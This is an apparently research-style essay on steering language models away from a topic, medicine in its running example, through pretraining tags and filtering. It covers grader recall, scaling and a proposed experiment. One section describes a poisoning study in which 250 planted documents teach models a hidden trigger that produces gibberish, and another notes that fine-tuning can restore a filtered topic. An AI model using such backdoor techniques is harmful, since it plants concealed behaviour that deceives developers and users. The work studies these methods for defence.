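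A medical passage that is 50 times as likely under the altered model as under the clean-tagged model counts as a fiftieth of a passage. Angell and colleagues altered their models by changing the activations, and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With a tagged model, the developer could use the medical tag instead of changing the activations. Mixing in some of the clean-tagged model's predictions at each token would ensure that the altered model can produce everything the clean-tagged model can. Angell and colleagues did not test topic tags, so a developer would first need to check the method against plain sampling at a rate high enough to measure both ways.

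Testers can also forecast failures from the prompts most likely to cause them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so the team could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

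### Grading with the program that made the labels

All these calculations assume that the grader correctly identifies medical content. When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for them was, and how many patients took part over what period. The question of thoroughness applies just as well to a topic test.

Korbak and colleagues graded the model with the same labeller they used in training. This is convenient and keeps the definition of unwanted text the same in training and testing. But the score then measures only what the labeller can detect, which is exactly what training has already taught the model to avoid.

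In the earlier example of a million documents, a model writing under the clean tag would produce a medical document about 0.02% of the time, and all of these would resemble the ones the labeller had missed. If the same labeller graded them, it would probably mark nearly all of them clean. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the labeller would keep missing the medical ones.

A labeller's recall can therefore be far higher on ordinary web pages than on the output of a model trained with its labels. If the grader finds only a share $r$ of the medical passages in that output, a test of $n$ passages with no flags puts an upper bound of roughly $3/(rn)$ on the rate of medical passages, instead of $3/n$. With 4,096 passages, the bound is 0.15% if the grader finds half of the medical passages and 0.7% if it finds a tenth.

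Using a different grader reduces the problem if that grader is independent of the labeller. Many classifiers learn from a larger model's judgements, so grading with that larger model could repeat the same mistakes. A better choice is a model from another family, given the developer's written definition of medicine and examples of text that falls just outside it. The definition must match the one used for labelling, because a grader that counts wellness as medicine will report failures in text that the developer meant to allow.

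Human reviewers should also check the grader's results, without knowing which model wrote each passage. They can usually read everything it flags, because even if it wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, a test of 4,096 will produce only about 41 false alarms. Reading a random sample of unflagged passages can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss very rare ones. To measure recall, the developer can hide known medical passages among the output, including some that use euphemisms or are in other languages. If the developer hides 300 such passages and the grader catches them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1% for passages of that kind.

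### Avoiding words and avoiding a subject

A search for medical words is a useful addition to these graders, but it can miss medical advice that doesn't use them. For example, "Take the white ones twice a day until the redness goes" doesn't mention a drug, illness or doctor. A model may learn to avoid medical words while still discussing medicine, so the developer should count responses that use the words separately from responses that discuss the topic.

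*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, May 2026) tried to measure this difference. It used 136 ordinary requests in which 17 kinds of concept, including weapons, self-harm and private data, might come up. One request was to describe an arctic environment, where the concept was a white bear. Llama 3.1 8B answered each request with no further instruction and with four different additions. The table shows how often the answers named the concept and how similar they were to it in meaning, as scored automatically.

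| Addition to the request | Answers that named the concept | Similarity to the concept | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Include the white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Do not mention the white bear | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

Explicit mentions of the forbidden concept fell from 48.3% to zero, but the answers were still slightly closer to it in meaning than answers given with no instruction. In matched comparisons, the difference in similarity was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Cohen's *d*, which measures the size of a difference relative to the variation in the data, was 0.23, where 0.2 is conventionally small. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much, with a *d* of 1.02.

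The fall from 48.3% to zero overstates the prohibition's effect, because 48.3% is the rate when the model was asked to *include* the concept. With no instruction, the model named it in only 10.0% of answers. The zero may also partly result from the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named a forbidden concept from their analysis of prohibitions, and 33 of the 408 answers are missing from the group told not to mention it. If all 33 were excluded for that reason, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly below the rate with no instruction.

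The evidence that the concept lingered in the answers is also mixed. Answers written under a ban on the concept were less similar to it than answers written under an unrelated ban, by 0.012 with an effect size of 0.26. Some of the rise in similarity over the group with no instruction may therefore come from adding any prohibition at all. However, answers that named the concept were excluded only from the direct-ban group, which probably lowered its average similarity, so the true effect could be larger than reported.

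The examples are more informative than the averages. When told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. A word search would not flag those answers, even though they would be unacceptable to a developer who wanted to avoid the whole subject.

A similarity score can't show whether the model stayed off the topic, because closely related subjects may be allowed. For example, a page about ticks is close in meaning to medicine, but the developer wants to keep it. A grader with a written definition of the topic can make that distinction. The comparison of written answers also covered only one model and used prohibitions in the prompt, so it doesn't show what effect a clean tag would have. If the training data had a tag marking text as free of some unrelated topic, that tag would be a useful control.

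### Tracing a failure to its cause

The training labeller is a poor final grader but useful for diagnosis. If it flags a medical passage that the model wrote under the clean tag, the labels could have taught the model to avoid such text, so the fault probably lies in training or generation. If it doesn't flag the passage, the model may have learned from similar training text that the labeller missed.

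| What the test finds | Likely cause | Step to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted medicine that the labeller doesn't flag | Missed text has the clean tag | Labelling: improve recall |
| Unprompted medicine that the labeller flags | The model hasn't learned the tag well | Training: use more tagged text or start earlier |
| A clean opening, with medicine several sentences later | The clean tag covers only the opening, or the model produces the medical tag | Generation: repeat the clean tag and block the medical one |
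| Medicine only after medical prompts, and more after longer ones | The context outweighs the tag | Training: tag each sentence. Generation: tag the prompt correctly |
| No biology, even when asked | The labeller flags too much, or guidance is too strong | Labelling if the problem remains without guidance, otherwise generation |
| Nonsense or constant repetition | Guidance is too strong | Generation: reduce the strength |
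| Medical advice without medical words | The controls target words instead of the subject | Topic definition and labelling: add paraphrases and euphemisms |
| Correct medical answers from a filtered model | The filter missed text, or permitted text teaches the same facts | Filtering: inspect what remains |
| Fast recovery after fine-tuning | The topic is easy to relearn | Filtering: try removing tokens, and reconsider publishing the parameters |
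| Medicine that people find and the grader doesn't | The grader has a blind spot, perhaps the labeller's too | Testing: replace the grader, then check the labels |

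## What happens to topic control as the training data grows

Topic control that works in an experiment with a few billion training tokens may fade when a developer trains on trillions. One reason is that a larger corpus contains more medical text that the labeller missed. Tagged text may also make up a smaller share of the data. Broader data may let a model work out medicine from neighbouring subjects, and a model that reads context better may rely less on the tag. These four claims need separate tests, because any of them can be true while the others are false.

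A larger corpus tends to come with a larger model and more compute, because developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of compute. So when topic control improves or gets worse with scale, the size of the corpus may not be the cause.

### More missed documents, the same share

In the running example, the labeller at the middle threshold missed 200 medical documents in a corpus of a million. If the mix of pages and the error rates stay the same, the number of missed documents grows in proportion to the corpus, while their share of the clean-tagged text stays at 0.02%. The last two columns give the results if one missed document in 100 mentions a common medical fact and one in 1,000 mentions a rarer one.

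| Documents in the corpus | Missed medical documents | Share of clean-tagged text | Mentions of the common fact | Mentions of the rarer fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 0.02% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02% | 20 | 2 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02% | 200 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 200 |

How often a model raises medicine probably follows the share of medical text in its data, because training rewards it for matching that share. The share is the same in every row. The effect of a medical prompt should also stay the same, because the odds under a clean tag depend on the labeller's error rates and the evidence in the prompt, but not on the size of the corpus.

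How much a model learns about a topic may depend instead on the number of missed pages, since a fact has to appear a certain number of times in the training data before the model learns it. This matters mainly for filtering, because a filtered model can learn about medicine only from the missed pages and the permitted text. A tagged model also learns from the correctly tagged pages, so a few thousand missed ones add little.

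The error rates may change, however. If a developer adds new languages and new kinds of forum to the corpus, the labeller will have to classify text unlike its training examples, and its recall will probably fall. Rathi and Radford also point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer training one of the most capable models has no such labeller.

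### How many times a model must see a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models remember by training them on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, university, employer and a few other details. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits were needed to store them. The models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is any statement of the fact, so a single pass through a corpus can supply many. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

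On these figures, text the filter missed could teach a model a good deal. At 500 million documents, the common fact in the table would have 1,000 mentions and the rarer one 100. But the models in those experiments trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, models with 100 exposures to each fact stored 20 times less. Even with 1,000 exposures, models trained on the mixture stored slightly less than a model that had 100 exposures and no useless text.

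Putting a special token in front of every biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The model learned on its own to prioritize remembering text with this token. A medical tag could have the same effect, so tagging may give a model better medical knowledge than ordinary pretraining would. That does no harm while the clean tag keeps the model off medical topics, but anyone who bypasses the tag benefits from the better knowledge.

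A model may also learn nothing from text repeated many times if that text makes up too small a share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with educational web pages. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve steadily above 30%. With the share held at 20%, the model still learned almost none of them after the team trained it for 16 times as long, by which point it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

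Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its loss the most. If a fact comes up rarely enough, the same capacity does more good elsewhere, such as in predicting ordinary web text. A larger model has capacity to spare for rarer facts. Write $M$ for the model's capacity and $\alpha$ for the rate at which larger models improve on web text. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is then

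$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

They measured an exponent of about 1.15, so a model ten times larger would learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears on the web.

For a filtered model, this makes model size as important as the number of missed documents. If only the corpus grows, each missed fact remains just as rare, and a small model may never learn it. A larger model can learn facts that appear less frequently, so as model size increases, facts that were too rare to matter can quite suddenly be learned. A filter that seems perfect on a small model could therefore fail on a larger one trained on the same data.

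How much a model learns from missed text also depends on how many different facts the text covers. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies but kept the set's share of the training data the same, the model learned four times as many facts, because it saw each remaining fact more often. By the same logic, a model would learn more from 2,000 missed pages about one illness than from 2,000 pages about 2,000 illnesses. If a labeller keeps missing the same euphemism, the text it misses will be concentrated in this way.

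### A behaviour planted by 250 documents

Models can learn some behaviours from very few examples, however large the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden rule in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger string and normal text otherwise. Each document they added to the training data began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

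The rule took hold at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the rule again took hold about equally well. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to changing the corpus alone.

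This does not necessarily show that the count of missed documents matters more than their share. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the data, so 100% of the texts containing it turned into gibberish, and adding ordinary text to the corpus could not lower that percentage. With a clean tag, only 0.02% of the documents that follow are missed medical documents, and adding ordinary text dilutes them further.

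The finding is more worrying for prompts that resemble the missed text. If the labeller never recognises "his fight with the big C" as medical, nearly every text that has both a clean tag and this phrase will go on to discuss cancer. The combination might occur only twice in a corpus of a million documents, which is too rare for a model to learn from, but it would occur 2,000 times in a corpus of a billion. Control could therefore get worse for this phrase as the corpus grows, even if the model brings up medicine unprompted at the same rate.

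Planting a behaviour can take as few as 250 documents, yet a model learned nothing from 3,000 mentions of each biography. A likely reason is that the gibberish rule is simple and improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens in each planted document, whereas the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, each of which helped with only a few tokens. Medicine includes both simple rules and separate facts. Telling anyone with a rash to see a doctor is probably as easy to learn as the gibberish rule, while the right dose of doxycycline is a separate fact, more like a birth date in a biography.

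### When only part of the corpus has tags

Suppose a developer tags 10 million documents and later adds 990 million untagged ones. The tagged share falls from 100% to 1%, and the tags might influence the model less.

Compute is not a strong reason to let this happen. Running a labeller takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training a model takes about six. A labeller with 200 million parameters therefore adds about 1% to the compute for training a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 0.1% for one with 70 billion. Labelling everything takes a smaller share of the training compute as models grow, unless the developer needs a larger labeller too.

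A small tagged share may also be enough. The trigger used by Souly and colleagues worked much like a tag, since it marked what kind of text came next, and the model learned to respond to it from a tiny share of the data. In a second experiment, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many trigger examples the model had seen. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token also worked when it marked an eighth of the text.

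However, a clean tag is harder to learn than either trigger. Gibberish and German differ from ordinary English at every token, while a clean tag on a rare topic adds very little information. The thresholds found by Gu and colleagues suggest that a small model might not learn such a tag if it were rare enough.

The order of the data could also matter. When Souly and colleagues continued training on ordinary text after the model had learned the German trigger, the trigger slowly became less reliable. A developer who tags only the early part of the corpus might see the same decline. None of these experiments measured how well a topic tag steers as its share of the data falls, so whether dilution weakens control remains open.

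### Working out medicine from its neighbours

A developer who removes medicine from the corpus but keeps biology, chemistry and veterinary science leaves many clues about medicine. A chemistry page may describe how a compound stops bacteria from making protein, a biology page may explain that ticks carry bacteria, and a page for farmers may report which compounds cured cattle. A model that combines these facts has learned something about treating people.

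*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact from training documents that each contain only a piece of the evidence. A model trained on clues about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without any clues in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs of a function, could define the function and calculate its inverse.

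These results show that a model can still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it is removed from the training data. But the Paris test is easier than the one a filtered model would face, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to recognise which city fitted the clues. A model trained without medicine might have no concept of Lyme disease to connect its clues to. Few medical facts can be inferred from related subjects as directly as a function can be inferred from its values. A model might infer from biology that an antibiotic would help after a tick bite, but it couldn't infer the dose.

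*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that models can learn from very poor data. The researchers shuffled each web page's words into random order and added the pages to the training data. This made models with 330 million parameters better at predicting normal text, provided that they trained for long enough, probably because words from the same page still appear together. A shuffled page about France, for example, still contains both "France" and "Paris". Similarly, a medical page may still contain useful associations after a token filter removes its most obvious terms.

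Rathi and Radford point out that labellers look for text that contains medical knowledge, which may not be the text that improves a model's medical ability. A page on statistics could help a model answer questions about drug trials, but a topic filter would rightly keep it because it contains no medicine.

More data could strengthen this effect by repeating each clue more often, if the added text is of the same kind, or by adding new kinds of clue, if it is broader. Roland and colleagues found that neighbouring text was enough to make a filtered model almost as good as an ordinary one at stories about eras, but they kept the amount of neighbouring text fixed. It is therefore plausible that inference defeats filtering as the corpus grows, but there is less evidence for this than for the finding that models infer a filtered topic from neighbouring text.

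### Reading context better and relying less on the tag

The last of the four claims is a hypothesis that none of the studies described here tests. Training rewards a model for using a tag only where the model can't tell the topic from the context. As the model sees more data, it gets better at recognising medicine from a few words, so there may be fewer places where the topic is unclear.

Castillo and colleagues spliced unrelated passages together with this problem in mind, to make the text less predictable from its context. They derive the value of a signal for a model that already reads the context perfectly, and a weaker model has more to gain from the signal. This suggests that the tag will matter less as a model improves, but the splicing was a precaution and did not test whether this happens.

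A simple theoretical model gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) imagines a corpus in which each document draws its tokens from one of $D$ topics. The best predictor averages over the topics according to how well they fit the context, as in the mixture equation. To pick out the right topic from $D$ possibilities, it needs a context of length

$$t \sim \log D$$

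The prompt length needed to identify the topic grows slowly with the number of topics because each token rules out a constant fraction of those remaining. Going from 24 topics to 24,000 roughly triples it. A broader corpus therefore makes short prompts a little harder to interpret, and a tag would stay useful for slightly longer. The theory does not include tags, so this is only an indication.

There is also a limit to how far a well-trained model should discount the tag. In the earlier calculation, a clean tag at the middle threshold divided the odds of a medical document by about 50. An ideal predictor would apply this factor whatever the size of the corpus. Further training should bring a real model's factor closer to 50, but without measurements we can't tell whether the tag's effect would grow or shrink as a result.

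In Castillo and colleagues' tests of resistance to attack, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, which had trained on over 10 trillion tokens, kept much less of their concept scores under the wording search than the fine-tuned Pythia, which had trained on 300 billion. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because Pythia's fine-tuning on steered conversations is a much more obvious explanation than its smaller corpus.

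### Results that point the other way

In two studies already described, control improved as training went on or as models grew. In the first, Korbak and colleagues measured their models repeatedly during training. Unwanted output fell throughout the 3.32 billion tokens for both tagging and filtering, with "no clear signs of a plateau". They expected a larger training set to reduce it further.

This experiment followed models of one size, 124 million parameters, through a single training run, so a model measured later had both seen more text and taken more training steps. The scores may have fallen because the model was still learning what the tags meant. That learning could take far fewer tokens than a large developer uses, and the scores don't show what happens once it is complete.

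The scores could also have hidden a plateau caused by missed text, because the labeller used in training graded the output.

Rathi and Radford provide the stronger evidence. They trained filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and increased the training data in proportion, so parameters and training tokens both rose about thirtyfold, and compute rose much more. The slowdown in learning medicine grew steadily with model size. In the largest models, it reached a factor of about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

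These factors compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and they can rise while the filtered model gets *better* at medicine. Suppose that the loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$ for ordinary models and as $C^{-0.03}$ for filtered ones. An ordinary model then reaches the filtered model's loss with compute $C^{0.6}$, so the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C^{0.6}} = C^{0.4}$$

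| Compute | Filtered model's medical loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 40 |

The exponents are invented, but Rathi and Radford do describe their result as a smaller exponent on medical text. A developer who cares about the advantage lost to filtering can use the slowdown as reported, while one who worries about what someone could do with the model needs the absolute figures. Those were still reassuring at 1.8 billion parameters, where the filtered models scored around chance on medical exams.

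In the same study, larger filtered models came closer to ordinary ones at telling medical words from other words, which should make it easier to train them to refuse medical questions. But with every method tested, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to regain the missing subject, relative to their pretraining compute. Filtering weakened more slowly as models grew than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

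Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that the filter misses. The falling threshold found by Gu and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Filtering would appear increasingly effective as ordinary models learned more about the subject than filtered ones, until the filtered model became large enough to learn from the missed text. We can infer little about where that point lies from the trend at 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion.

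### The rising price of filtering

Filtering could also become less attractive with scale, however well it works. Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers should filter web text for quality at all. They applied five common filters to random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter, which removed pages with too few ordinary English words such as "the" and "of", kept half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%.

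The team then trained models with up to a billion parameters on a sample of 670 million tokens, with and without the filters, until each model stopped improving. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample did worse than four of the five filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters and above, it did better than all five after enough passes through the data. Large models can apparently learn from poor pages without getting worse at predicting good ones.

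With larger samples, models needed more passes through the data before training on unfiltered text worked better than filtering. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through 10 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. From this pattern, the team predicted that unfiltered text would work better on a crawl of 240 trillion tokens at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ they give for the largest current training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates from at most 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger.

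These were quality filters, whereas a topic filter is meant to take away an ability, such as predicting medical text. But every topic filter also removes some permitted text by mistake. At the middle threshold, the labeller wrongly flags roughly 1% of the corpus, about as many documents as it rightly flags. Losing these documents may not hurt a small model. If Mohri and colleagues are right, a model with much more compute would have learned something from nearly all of them, so removing them would do more harm, a loss that tagging avoids.

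Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about strict filters. They found that larger models could learn permitted subjects from the text a very strict filter left, although the filtering still made them worse across the board. The same ability to learn from little text could help a model learn medicine from the medical pages the filter missed.

If developers stop filtering for quality, labelling a topic will also become harder. One standard set of quality filters kept only 13% of the crawl, so without them the labeller would have nearly eight times as much text to process, much of it spam or in other languages. Low-quality web text is also unlikely to teach a model false medical claims instead of true ones. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages matching exam questions on medical genetics, and found about 12 times as many pages that supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

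### An experiment that would settle the question

The table shows what grew in each of the main studies.

| Study | What grew | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Training tokens seen by one size of model | Toxicity, personal data and code style under a tag | Unwanted output kept falling |
| Rathi and Radford | Parameters, data and compute together | Prediction of medical text after filtering | The gap to unfiltered models widened |
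| Souly and colleagues | Mostly model and corpus together, but also the corpus for a fixed model | A planted response to a trigger | The same number of documents was enough |
| Gu and colleagues | Model size, share of the data and length of training, separately | Memory for biographies | Almost nothing below a threshold |
| Mohri and colleagues | Corpus, model and number of passes | General prediction after quality filtering | Unfiltered text won with enough compute |

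None of the studies described here varies only the size of the corpus and measures how well tags control a named topic. An experiment to test this could use a billion-parameter model and proceed as follows.

1. Draw corpora of 10, 30, 100 and 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of pages, each containing the smaller ones. Label them all with the same program, and train one model on each in a single pass.
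2. Train another model on the 30-billion-token corpus for about three passes and compare it with the model that saw 100 billion tokens once. The two train for almost equally long, so a difference between them comes from the amount of distinct text.
3. Hide known medical documents under the clean tag. In one series, keep them at 1% of the clean text. In another, keep their number fixed while the corpus grows.
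4. Repeat the training with filtering, letting the same hidden documents through, and once more with no tags or filter.
5. Test all the models with a grader independent of the labeller.

Hiding so many documents makes the effect easy to measure. At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 unprompted passages would contain about 100 medical ones, enough to detect a change of about a third, compared with only two at the running example's rate of 0.02%.

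Each claim predicts a different result.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed text accumulates | Hidden documents at a fixed share and at a fixed number | Filtered models know more medicine as the number rises, even at the same share |
| Tagged text becomes too rare | A fixed amount of tagged text in ever larger corpora | The clean tag has less effect |
| Models infer the topic | Filtered models with and without extra biology and chemistry | More correct medical answers with the extra text, and a larger gain in larger corpora |
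| Better readers ignore the tag | The same medical prompts with and without the clean tag | The tag changes the odds of a medical continuation less as the corpus grows |

The prompts for the last comparison should range from one medical sentence to five, because the tag can affect the topic most when the prompt has not already determined it. The odds of a medical continuation are a better measure than the percentage, which can hardly change once it is close to 0% or 100%.

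Training one series of four models would take about $2.6\times10^{21}$ operations, or roughly a 190,000th of the largest current run by Mohri and colleagues' figure. The full design needs several such series. A team should also repeat at least one of them with a smaller and a larger model, since a missed fact that is too rare for a one-billion-parameter model to learn may not be too rare for a ten-billion-parameter model.
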